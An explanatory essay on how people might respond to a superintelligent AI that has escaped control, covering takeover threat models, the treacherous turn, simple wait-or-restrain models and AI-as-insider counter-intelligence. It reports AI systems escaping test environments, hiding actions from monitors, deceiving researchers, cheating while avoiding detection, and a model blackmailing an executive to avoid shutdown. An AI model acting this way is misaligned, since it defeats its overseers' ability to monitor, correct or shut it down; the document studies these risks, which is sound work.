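# Whether humans should wait, restrain or attack when a superintelligent AI takes power

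## What is the choice between waiting, restraining and attacking?

A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, might one day escape human control. Most writing on AI safety is about how to prevent that. A smaller and newer literature covers what people should do once it has happened. Broadly, they could wait to see what the AI does, restrict it, try to destroy it, or try to negotiate with it. No such AI exists. Several AI systems got around their operators' limits in 2026, but none was superintelligent, so anyone studying the question has to rely on argument, analogy and planning exercises.

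Suppose an AI runs in data centres in many countries. Over several years, shipping companies and grid operators have handed it their scheduling, and it now decides which freight moves where and how much power each station sends out. One day it stops accepting instructions. When operators change a setting, it reverts within the hour. The trains still run, the lights stay on and nobody has come to harm. The AI has sent every government the same short message, saying that it will go on managing freight and power and that people will benefit.

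### The four responses

Waiting means leaving the AI in charge and watching it. Governments could still take precautions without interfering with the AI. Grid operators could train staff to run power stations by hand, hospitals could stockpile fuel, and engineers could check whether the AI does what it promised.

Restraint, which some writers call shackling, means limiting what an AI can do without destroying it. Engineers might disconnect power stations from the AI's network and return them to human dispatchers, cap the number of chips it can use, or cut the links between its data centres so that its copies cannot coordinate.

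An attack aims to destroy or disable the AI or the infrastructure it runs on. It could be as small as wiping the machines in one building, or as large as governments bombing data centres on several continents or shutting down the power grid that supplies them.

Governments would bargain by offering the AI something it appears to want, perhaps a guaranteed supply of chips and electricity, if it hands back the power stations. Such a deal faces what theorists of war call a commitment problem, in which both parties would gain from an agreement but one cannot trust the other to keep it later. The AI may be much stronger next year, and governments may then have no way to enforce the deal.

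Waiting, restraining and attacking are not always easy to tell apart. Engineers who cut the power to a data centre are restraining the AI if they keep its stored copy and plan to restart it, and attacking it if they plan to erase it. The AI might be unable to tell which for the first few hours. Governments can also combine responses, for example by negotiating while they prepare to attack.

### What the terms mean

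*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), defines *superintelligence* as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". This definition covers only thinking, not what machines, money or authority the AI has, so a superintelligence could in principle be locked in one building.

Some scholars reject the concept of superintelligence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* calls it "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and describes a future in which people and organisations keep control and the large economic effects take decades. If that is right, the Monday case may never arise in its full form. But the case only requires an AI that can keep control of the grid while people try to take it back, which is less than the definition of superintelligence requires. An AI might manage that partly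 because so much depends on it that nobody dares switch it off. Doubts about superhuman minds are a weaker reason to rule that out.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report 2026's definition of *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A *rogue AI* is a system responsible for such a loss. Gruetzemacher uses the term more narrowly, for an AI that seeks power, has embedded itself deeply and actively resists people. He also allows for accidental losses of control that involve no scheming AI, as when many AI systems interact faster than anyone can supervise. The wider sense of "rogue" suits the Monday case better because nobody yet knows the AI's goals.

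An *AI takeover* goes further, because one or more AI systems gain power over humanity's future that humans did not grant and cannot take back. Self-copying programs that clog the world's networks are out of control, but they have not taken over, because they don't govern anything. The freight-and-power AI is harder to classify. People gave it the job of scheduling but never agreed that it could keep the job against their wishes, and they may find out only by trying whether they can take the job back.

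A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a state with such a lead as having a "strategic monopoly" that leaves rivals subject to its will. They distinguish this from a lesser dominance, in which a state can subdue its adversaries but their nuclear deterrent survives. The same distinction applies to an AI. An AI that controls freight has enormous leverage, but people keep something like a deterrent as long as they can cut its electricity and survive the consequences.

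### How far the AI has spread

Whether each response can work, and what people would lose by choosing it, depends heavily on the AI's *reach*, meaning how far it has spread through computers, infrastructure and institutions. Reach has three stages, and the same AI might pass through all of them.

Suppose the refusal had come years earlier, when the AI was still *confined*. It runs in one company's building and draws up timetables for one railway. When it rejects an instruction, a technician shuts down the racks, and the company spends a week apologising to its customers. Attacking the AI does little damage here, and restraining it does even less. Even waiting is fairly safe, provided somebody makes sure the AI cannot copy itself elsewhere.

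Gruetzemacher calls the end of this stage the "self-exfiltration window". During this window, a highly capable AI has begun to act independently but has not yet set up spare copies or infrastructure, so people can still identify the machines it needs. He expects the window to be small and to end abruptly. He thinks that once closing a single data centre is no longer enough, closing two or three probably won't be either, because by then the AI is likely to exist in many places or to be working with others.

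By Monday the AI is *widespread but dependent on humans*. Closing one building now achieves little, but the AI still depends on things that people build and repair. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need in order to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. People could cut the AI off at each of these, but they depend on much of the same infrastructure themselves. According to Gruetzemacher, an emergency shutdown of power and production would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions. Shutting down the AI, which a technician could once have done, would now require governments to inflict a catastrophe on their own populations.

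An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working. Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, a feature on a book by the writer Gregory Stock, offers the hopeful view that a future AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it. That is a decent reason to expect the AI to be cautious at first. But the protection lasts only as long as people remain useful, so it offers little reassurance about the following decade.

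An AI becomes *self-sufficient* when its own robots mine, build and repair, and its power plants and chip factories need no human staff. Shutting down the human power grid would then hurt only humans. Restraint fails because humans have nothing left to withhold, and they have little to bargain with unless the AI happens to value something that only people can give. Humans can still wait, but they have few real alternatives.

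These stages only partly match the division between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery. An AI that one technician can switch off would not ordinarily count as a loss of control, though Gruetzemacher allows that even an incident within a single facility could prove extremely costly. A widespread AI that still depends on people is the typical "extremely costly" case, and a self-sufficient AI is the most likely to make recovery impossible. But a dependent AI might also make recovery impossible if it could persuade or frighten enough of the people able to switch it off, and a self-sufficient AI with a single remote base might still lose a war. The match is inexact because people's chances of recovery depend on how well they have prepared as well as on the AI's reach.

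Gruetzemacher says recovery becomes impossible at the threshold where an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. Much of his response framework aims to raise that threshold in advance, for instance with hand-operated shutdown controls at power plants. He adds that an impossible recovery could mean a dystopia or people pushed permanently to the margins, and not necessarily extinction. Either way, people could not later change the outcome, even if life under the AI seemed mild.

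### Prevention, pre-emption and counter-intelligence

Strategists distinguish two kinds of first strike. A *preventive* strike responds to a threat that may grow later, and a *pre-emptive* strike responds to an attack that seems imminent. If governments bombed an AI's data centres on Monday, when it had hurt nobody and showed no sign of being about to, the strike would be preventive. If on Thursday engineers intercepted the AI's schedule for cutting the power to every hospital at midnight, a strike at eleven would be pre-emptive. The bombing could be identical on both days, but the evidence and the case for it would be very different.

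The usual precedents for preventive attack come from the nuclear age. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the nuclear war they were meant to prevent has not happened. This is some evidence for patience, but it may not carry over to a superintelligent AI, because the nuclear rivals stayed about as intelligent as the states that feared them. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss states that sabotage a rival's AI project, or strike its data centres, before the rival can dominate them. An attack on an AI that has already escaped its makers' control would instead have to defeat the AI itself.

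In the Monday case, the AI has already taken something. Dispatchers who retake the power stations could fairly say that they are recovering what was theirs, and that no theory of first strikes applies to them. This argument supports restraint quite well, but it is much weaker as a justification for governments to destroy the AI outright for fear of what it might do next.

*Counter-intelligence* ordinarily means finding and defeating hostile agents who hold trusted access, such as a clerk who knows the combination to the safe but works for someone else. The analogy fits the freight-and-power AI because its operators gave it their passwords. A counter-intelligence officer would want to know which systems the AI can reach, whether all its copies are acting together, whether any staff now take its side, and whether the monitoring tools are still accurate. Officers also sometimes leave a suspect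 in place to watch him or feed him false information, so counter-intelligence can involve waiting and restraint as well as arrest.

The looser use of "counter-intelligence" is close to a pun. Because the AI is itself an intelligence, the word comes to mean any action against a hostile mind, including air strikes. This use assumes that the AI is hostile. On Monday that is still in doubt, and ordinary counter-intelligence consists largely of methods for settling such doubts.

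### Michael Bess on a rapid takeoff

How many of these responses remain open depends a good deal on speed. Michael Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, gives one of the bleaker accounts in *Planet in Peril* (2022). He argues that people have become good at controlling objects and animals but remain bad at controlling one another, because people are agents who deceive, surprise and outwit those who try to manage them. In the chapter *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents*, he writes that people can easily control today's narrow AI, but that general AI would behave as an agent and be far harder to manage. Bess also raises the prospect that a machine could improve itself repeatedly until it no longer resembles what its designers built, and he reports that some prominent AI researchers fear a complete loss of control over such machines.

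He works through the process in an appendix to an earlier book, *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, which is on his website. A robot with human-level intelligence looks for ways to improve its performance, finds several dozen, and rebuilds itself. Now smarter, it does this again. The third round takes about half as long as the first. Within weeks the machine is unrecognisable, and it keeps redesigning itself every few hours.

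The estimate of "weeks" depends on each round of improvement being shorter than the last by a constant factor. If the third round takes half as long as the first, each round takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The total for any number of rounds then stays below 1/(1 − 0.71), or roughly 3.4 times the length of the first. If the first round takes ten days, the whole process would take less than about 34 days. But if later improvements are harder to find, or need new chips and slow physical experiments, the rounds stop getting shorter and the process takes years.

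Bess thinks that superintelligent machines might be benign, indifferent or harmful, and that people would have "no way of knowing" which until they had built them and dealt with them. If things went badly, it would be much too late by then. He also doesn't expect built-in safeguards to hold, because a truly autonomous machine would bypass its failsafes and reinterpret its moral rules. If he is right, people would probably be at the machine's mercy, with no reliable way to tell what it intended.

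The part about safeguards is the weaker half of this argument. A machine may be able to reinterpret its rules without wanting to, just as many autonomous people keep rules they could evade. Even a machine that wanted to escape might fail. Gruetzemacher's proposals rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can remove, and a chip cannot compute without electricity. But these limits help only where people still control the electricity, and a takeoff of a few weeks might leave them little time to secure it.

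Bess's uncertainty about the AI's intentions is harder to dismiss, and it sets him apart from the most pessimistic writers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. As their book's title indicates, they expect everyone to die as a result. Someone who shares their confidence would give the AI's friendly message no weight and see little point in waiting to learn more. Bess thinks the message might be sincere, and that an attack might destroy a benefactor or turn an indifferent machine hostile.

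The refusal on Monday doesn't settle whether the AI means harm either. Another chapter of *Planet in Peril*, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that advanced machines will need to be able to refuse certain human commands. An AI that declines an order to black out a hospital, for example, is behaving well. The freight-and-power AI refuses every command, which is more worrying but still falls short of proof.

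Bess concludes that people should put off creating such machines until they are certain that the machines would do no harm. That advice comes too late for anyone facing the Monday case, and his account applies to them most directly if the takeoff takes only weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a slower course, in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years. People would still face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, but they might see the AI's reach growing while they still ran the mines, power plants and chip factories it needed.

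## When is it better to act early than to wait?

A slow takeoff would give people years to find out what the AI wants, but the AI may become harder to stop with each month they take.

### The case for waiting

The freight-and-power AI may be telling the truth. If so, governments that bomb its data centres on Monday afternoon will wreck their own power supply to remove an AI that was running it well. If they also erase every copy, they cannot correct the mistake.

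Humans could lose a great deal by attacking a benign superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Amodei is discussing whether to build powerful AI, but his point also applies to destroying it. If a benign superintelligence would have cured cancer in five years, destroying it would let people die whom the cure would have saved.

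Waiting also lets people decide later, when they know more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. A government can delay an attack from Monday to Friday, but if it erases the AI on Monday, it cannot bring the AI back when engineers discover on Friday that it was harmless. Waiting has option value only if useful evidence arrives by Friday and the attack would still work then.

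### The case for acting early

Delaying an attack may make it much less likely to succeed. Once the AI has spread beyond its first building, it can use each month to place more copies and take over more equipment. People also get worse at managing without it. The dispatchers who remember how to balance the grid by hand retire, and more businesses come to rely on the AI and lobby against interfering with it.

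People can act early without destroying anything. Engineers could take back the power stations, keep the AI's stored copies and study them, and return the stations if they find nothing wrong. A benign AI would lose some time. This weakens the argument from option value, because people can usually reverse their decision if they restrain a benign AI, but may not be able to if they leave a hostile one alone.

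### An illustrative model

A small model puts both cases on one scale. Its numbers are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose the AI is hostile with probability q and otherwise benign. Keeping a benign AI is worth 1, and living under a hostile one is worth 0. If people intervene, a benign AI yields, while a hostile one resists and people beat it with probability s. A successful intervention is worth R, which is less than 1 because people lose the AI's help and perhaps damage other things. A failed intervention is worth 0.

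Never acting then scores 1 − q, the chance that the AI was benign all along. Acting scores (1 − q)R + qsR. Acting is better when

q/(1 − q) > (1 − R)/(sR).

The left side is the odds that the AI is hostile. On the right, the numerator is what people lose by acting early if the AI is benign, and the denominator is what they can expect to save if it is hostile.

Restraint that does little damage might have R = 0.9 and s = 0.8. The right side is then 0.1/0.72, or about 0.14, so restraint is worthwhile once the chance of hostility exceeds about 12%. A destructive attack might have R = 0.6 and s = 0.5, which raises the threshold to about 57%. A government that put the chance of hostility at 45% should therefore restrain the AI but not attack it.

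So far we have assumed that people must act now or never. Suppose instead that they can wait and intervene only if they get a warning. Let d be the share of hostile AIs that they detect in time, and let s′ be their chance of success if they intervene at that point. With no false alarms, waiting scores (1 − q) + q × d × s′ × R. If the chance of hostility is 20%, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Score |
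|---|---|
| Attack now | 0.540 |
| Never act | 0.800 |
| Wait, then restrain (half detected, s′ = 0.4) | 0.836 |
| Restrain now | 0.864 |
| Wait, then restrain (90% detected, s′ = 0.7) | 0.913 |

Waiting for a warning is always better than promising never to act, by an amount called the option value. Waiting is better than restraint now only if d × s′ exceeds about 0.36 here, where d is the share of hostile AIs that people can detect and s′ is the share of detected ones they can then defeat. If both were 60%, people would roughly break even.

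The right policy also depends on how likely people initially think it is that the AI is hostile. Waiting is better than immediate restraint if that probability is below about 40% with the good warning system, or below about 16% with the poor one.

Worse, delay can remove the case for restraint without any new evidence that the AI is safe. The threshold for restraint rises as s falls, from 12% when s is 0.8 to about 22% when s is 0.4 and 53% when s is 0.1. If a government has a 20% suspicion and waits while s falls from 0.8 to 0.4, restraint no longer beats leaving the AI alone. This happens only because the government has become less able to act against the AI.

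Among other things, the model leaves out the possibility that a benign AI might not yield, for instance if it believed that hospitals would lose power without it, and that an intervention might turn an indifferent AI into an enemy. False alarms would also make waiting worse. If one benign AI in ten set off the alarm, waiting would lose only 0.008 when humans responded by restraining the AI, but 0.032 when they attacked it.

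Life under a hostile AI might also be worth more than nothing. Gruetzemacher allows that people could survive at the margins of such a world. If that survival is worth 0.3 and a failed intervention would lose it, the threshold for restraint rises from 12% to 19%. The attack, which has a 50% chance of securing a world worth 0.6, is then worth no more than waiting, even if the AI is certainly hostile.

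Experts would disagree about which numbers to use. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) built a more detailed risk model and found that differences in expert judgement had a large effect on the estimated chance of catastrophe. The best strength of confinement also depended on quantities that the experts disputed. This disagreement is a reason to distrust any single threshold, including the 12% and 57% above. The comparison between low-harm restraint and a destructive attack is more reliable, because an intervention that does less harm and works more often needs less suspicion to justify it, whatever the exact figures.

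The most doubtful simplification is that d is fixed, because a hostile AI that knows people are waiting for a warning has a strong incentive not to give one.

### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom named this problem the *treacherous turn* in *Superintelligence*. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines driverless trucks and military drones having fewer accidents over the years as their software improves. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). It behaves impeccably, so they let it out, and once it is strong enough, it turns on them without warning.

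An AI that has cooperated with people can turn against them without any change in its goals. The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* explains the shift by the AI's growing power. While the AI is weak, it does best by trading with people and appearing friendly, because they could otherwise shut it down or alter its goals. Once it can resist shutdown and take what it wants by force, it no longer needs their goodwill.

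Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. With the same 20% starting chance of hostility, a blameless five-year record would cut the chance to about 2% if only one hostile AI in ten could keep it up, but only to about 18% if nine in ten could. Running the same tests a thousand more times won't help much, because an AI that can recognise and pass one test can probably pass the rest.

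Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI that did not mind being shut down might deliberately malfunction in a way that reassured its engineers, so that they drew the wrong lesson and trusted its successor more. In another of his examples, an AI aims to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving useful answers and earning money, until it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

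The sponsor's AI is the more troubling example for anyone thinking of waiting, because at first it has no harmful plan to detect. An AI told to prevent blackouts might run the grid well for ten years and then conclude that it could end blackouts entirely by forbidding people to use electricity. Engineers who inspected it in the third year could truthfully report that it had no plan to harm anyone.

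The possibility of a treacherous turn makes waiting for a warning less valuable, but it does little to justify an attack that needs a 57% chance of hostility. Benign AIs behave well too, so good behaviour is never a reason to become more suspicious. Even if every hostile AI could fake good behaviour perfectly, the chance of hostility would stay at 20%.

### Might a hostile AI move too early?

The treacherous turn requires patience and good judgement. States often lack both, and start wars they should have postponed or avoided. An AI might similarly overrate its chances, or rush because it expected its developers to replace it or a stronger AI to appear. A failed attempt would give people clear evidence of the danger, and probably the political will to act on it.

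If hostile AIs tend to act too soon, then a lack of hostile action is evidence that an AI isn't hostile. Suppose the chance of hostility starts at 20%, and half of hostile AIs would have tried something by now. If nothing has happened, the chance falls to about 11%, just below the 12% at which restraint with few downsides becomes worthwhile. If only one in ten would have tried something, the chance falls to about 18%, and restraint still looks worthwhile. So two governments could agree about everything else and still choose differently because they disagree about how long a hostile AI would wait.

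Peace so far is evidence of an AI's intentions only if the AI had a real opportunity to attack. The strongest evidence would come from an AI that could plausibly win a fight and did not start one, but by then people would have lost most of their ability to stop it if they had misjudged it. Even if that AI is harmless, a more capable successor might not be.

Early attempts to take power would also come mainly from the AIs that are worst at hiding or at judging their chances. People would defeat these AIs and might conclude that their methods work in general, when they had only worked against clumsy opponents.

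Incidents in 2026 suggest that AI systems will break rules long before they are strong enough to get away with it, though none of these incidents was an attempt to take power. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists several that companies disclosed between July and September. OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google reported break-ins by their own models during security tests.

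An early blunder is useful only if somebody sees it early, and people were slow to notice. Google's break-ins happened in May, and the company disclosed them in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. OpenAI trained models for months while the models shared an unofficial message board, and it found this out only after the attack on Hugging Face, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026).

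On balance, the reply to Bostrom is convincing for AI systems roughly like today's, and people still developing such systems can expect some warnings. It is much less convincing for a superintelligence, where getting no warning would matter most.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom's later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is surprisingly favorable to taking the risk of building a superintelligence. He asks when people should build one, not what to do about one that has escaped. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people already die each day without superintelligence, and a successful one might cure most of what kills them.

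His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 with superintelligent medicine. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

This doesn't mean that people should accept a 97% risk if they could wait for a smaller one. When Bostrom adds a choice of dates, each year of delay lets safety research reduce the risk, but about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. The best launch date comes roughly when another year of research would save fewer lives than the delay costs. In his notation, the best delay is

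t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. (If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.) Take a starting risk of 20%. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a delay of about three years. If it removes only 1% a year, waiting buys too little and the best choice is to launch immediately. If it removes 90% a year, a little over a year is enough.

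He argues that the most useful time to pause is after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. They can then test the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and he expects especially rapid progress in the first weeks or months of this. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build such a system quickly and then take time before deploying it widely.

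In another version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best plan is then to adjust the launch date to the results, launching sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly. This flexibility is another example of option value. But the model assumes that a dangerous system cannot disguise itself. An AI capable of a treacherous turn would pass the tests, and developers would launch it early.

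This reasoning does not carry directly over to the Monday case, because Bostrom assumes that people still control the machine. In his model, they keep the system switched off, or at least sealed off, while they make it safer. Waiting on Monday would leave a running AI in charge of the grid after people have lost control of it, so the extra time may help the AI instead.

His life expectancies strengthen one argument for waiting. If destroying a benign AI meant giving up superintelligent medicine for good, R would be only 40/1,400, or about 0.03. With a 50% chance of success, an attack would then be worthwhile only if the chance of hostility were above 98%. That threshold would drop sharply if people could build a safer AI a decade later, so it depends heavily on whether an attack would destroy one AI or the ability to make any.

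The figures also count only people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, and someone who includes them would accept a far smaller risk of extinction, because extinction would prevent all those later lives. He also stresses that a badly run pause could do harm. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people will be less willing to pause when it matters. Similarly, governments that restrained a harmless AI could find people less willing to support restraint the next time they warned of a danger.

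Waiting may also continue after the evidence comes in. In a footnote, Bostrom uses a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water to explain why people might put off launching a superintelligence for ever, each time deciding "not today". Ministers who dread a blackout could put off confronting a superintelligence in the same way.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

People lose the least by stopping an AI while it is still confined. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give a rough idea of how little.

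In August, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was slowing development because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety.

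OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reports that during the pause, the company set teams of AI agents to break out of its own test environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

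OpenAI's repairs may be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

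Late in September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI described the problems more mildly, mentioning "staying within scope and authorization". It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months later. By then the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so holding back a flagship product had evidently not ruined it.

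OpenAI paused its training after something had gone wrong, an example of waiting for a warning. Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

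Delaying a training run until January would not cut off anyone's electricity. In the wait-or-act model, a delay like this might leave R at 0.99 and s at 0.95. These numbers are also guesses, but with them, a chance of hostility of about 1% would be enough to justify stopping.

In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Whichever company stops first loses ground to its rivals, which helps explain why a company might hesitate over a pause that would do the world almost no harm. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the pause and will make up some of the lost time, as UA.News notes in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

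Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) doubts that the pause hurt Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company can check the original start date or the new one, and Anthropic had released new versions of its models earlier in November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the news broke, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. These are fair reasons not to treat the delay as a great sacrifice. They also suggest that a developer can stop early without scaring off investors.

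Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants a pause as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate that agreement. The 2026 pauses can't settle this disagreement because they lasted only weeks and the companies kept selling their existing products. No developer has yet had to switch off an AI that millions of people relied on.

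## Would humans know in time that an AI was hostile?

A developer can delay a training run on little more than a suspicion, but governments facing the freight-and-power AI would want better evidence before they put their electricity at risk. In the wait-or-act model, waiting for a warning was worthwhile only if people could detect a good share of hostile AIs early enough to defeat them. Intelligence agencies have long faced the similar problem of finding a few disloyal people among thousands of trusted staff, and their record isn't especially encouraging.

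### The AI as an insider

In June 2025, Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of an email account at a fictional company. Claude read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and most of them showed some tendency to blackmail.

The intelligence scholar Melissa Graves argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026) that counter-intelligence officers have long studied similar cases, in which someone with legitimate access uses it in a way the institution never authorised. Once an organisation gives an AI access, tasks and some discretion, the AI is in much the same position as a trusted employee, although Graves doesn't think AI systems betray anyone for money or ideology.

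Graves excludes ordinary failures from counter-intelligence, treating invented answers as an accuracy problem and vulnerability to outside break-ins as a cybersecurity problem. Counter-intelligence applies when a system has trusted access, some freedom to act and enough influence to shape what people believe, and its workings are hard to inspect. The freight-and-power AI fits this description well. It runs the grid and reports on it to its supervisors, so if it were diverting electricity to a new data centre, it could leave that out of the morning report.

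Human insiders have evaded monitoring for years. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in the FBI's counter-intelligence branch, and the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. At the CIA, Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible income. Graves thinks the closest parallel to a hostile AI is Kim Philby, a Soviet spy who headed the section of Britain's MI6 that hunted Soviet spies. Philby could see whom his colleagues suspected, and so could an AI that ran its operators' monitoring software.

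People can also misread the evidence they have. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israel received reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations. Its intelligence officers assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had air superiority, so they gave the reports too little weight. A government that had relied on an AI for ten peaceful years might similarly explain away the AI's refusal on Monday.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, applies the same idea to American security rules. The official definition of insider risk covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so officials could treat an AI as a risk without first deciding whether it has intentions. However, most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that enforce them may not cover AI.

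Apollo Research wants agencies to test AI systems adversarially in the settings where they will be used, and to monitor them continuously after deployment. It also wants controls that would stop an AI from doing harm even if it evaded the tests and monitoring. These controls matter most against a superintelligence, because they are the only part of the plan that still works if nobody realises the AI is hostile.

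The memo calls the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. That fairly describes the damage an AI could do, but it overstates how similar investigating an AI is to investigating a staff member.

### What carries over from human spies

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares human and AI insiders. Paul Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer is an AI researcher. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and find that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person".

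Limiting access is the measure that applies best to AI. An AI with no connection to a hospital's power supply can't cut it off, whatever its motives, just as a clerk who doesn't know the combination can't open the safe. But organisations buy AI because it can process enormous amounts of data, so they tend to give it wide access from the start, and that access tends to grow. Employees keep old permissions when they change jobs, and Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI might persuade a systems manager that it couldn't do its work without new ones. On Monday it is too late to limit access as a precaution, because anyone who tries to reduce the AI's access is already trying to restrain it.

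Vetting applies less directly to an AI. It has no former employers to call and, at present, no criminal record, though Martin and Mercer imagine that a public body could keep records of AI wrongdoing. But developers can examine the data that shaped the AI and run a huge number of tests on it, perhaps in a single day. Graves adds that agencies should repeat the vetting, as they do with cleared staff, because updates may change an AI. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original system did.

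Watching for anomalies works if somebody knows what normal behaviour looks like. Graves describes an AI counter-intelligence officer who would check which data each system had accessed and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. This is feasible for an AI that summarises reports, but much harder for a superintelligence that balances a continental grid in ways no dispatcher fully understands, since almost everything it does may look odd. Martin and Mercer also point out that an AI's training data probably includes every publicly known insider case, so it may have learned what investigators look for.

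Other methods depend on the suspect being human. Financial investigation helped to catch Ames, but an AI has no use for personal luxuries. Investigators might instead look for unexplained use of electricity or computing power. They can also check decades of a human suspect's friendships, debts and travel, whereas an AI may be only a few months old, with a history found mostly in its developer's own files.

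A human spy also has only one body, so the FBI could have shut Hanssen out by cancelling his pass. But operators who disconnect one copy of an AI may leave thousands running. They also can't rely on one copy to report another, because if one is hostile the rest probably are too. Martin and Mercer propose having AI models from different vendors check each other's work, much as colleagues notice when someone in the office behaves strangely. This helps only if the models don't collude.

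No one can threaten an AI with prison either. The nearest sanction Martin and Mercer list is decommissioning, which might make matters worse, since Claude blackmailed Kyle in Anthropic's test to avoid being shut down. Three months before that test, Martin and Mercer thought an AI was unlikely to turn hostile solely because its owners were about to retire it. Their judgement now looks optimistic, although Anthropic built the scenario to provoke such behaviour and suspects that Claude was copying fiction about rebellious machines.

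The largest difference between investigating a spy and investigating an AI helps the investigators, because engineers can pause an AI, copy it and study what happens inside it. Graves describes an Anthropic tool, the Natural Language Autoencoder, that translates some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Its translations suggested that two Claude models more often believed they were being tested than they said. In one case, a model cheated on a training task while its internal activity indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection, which its visible answers might never have revealed.

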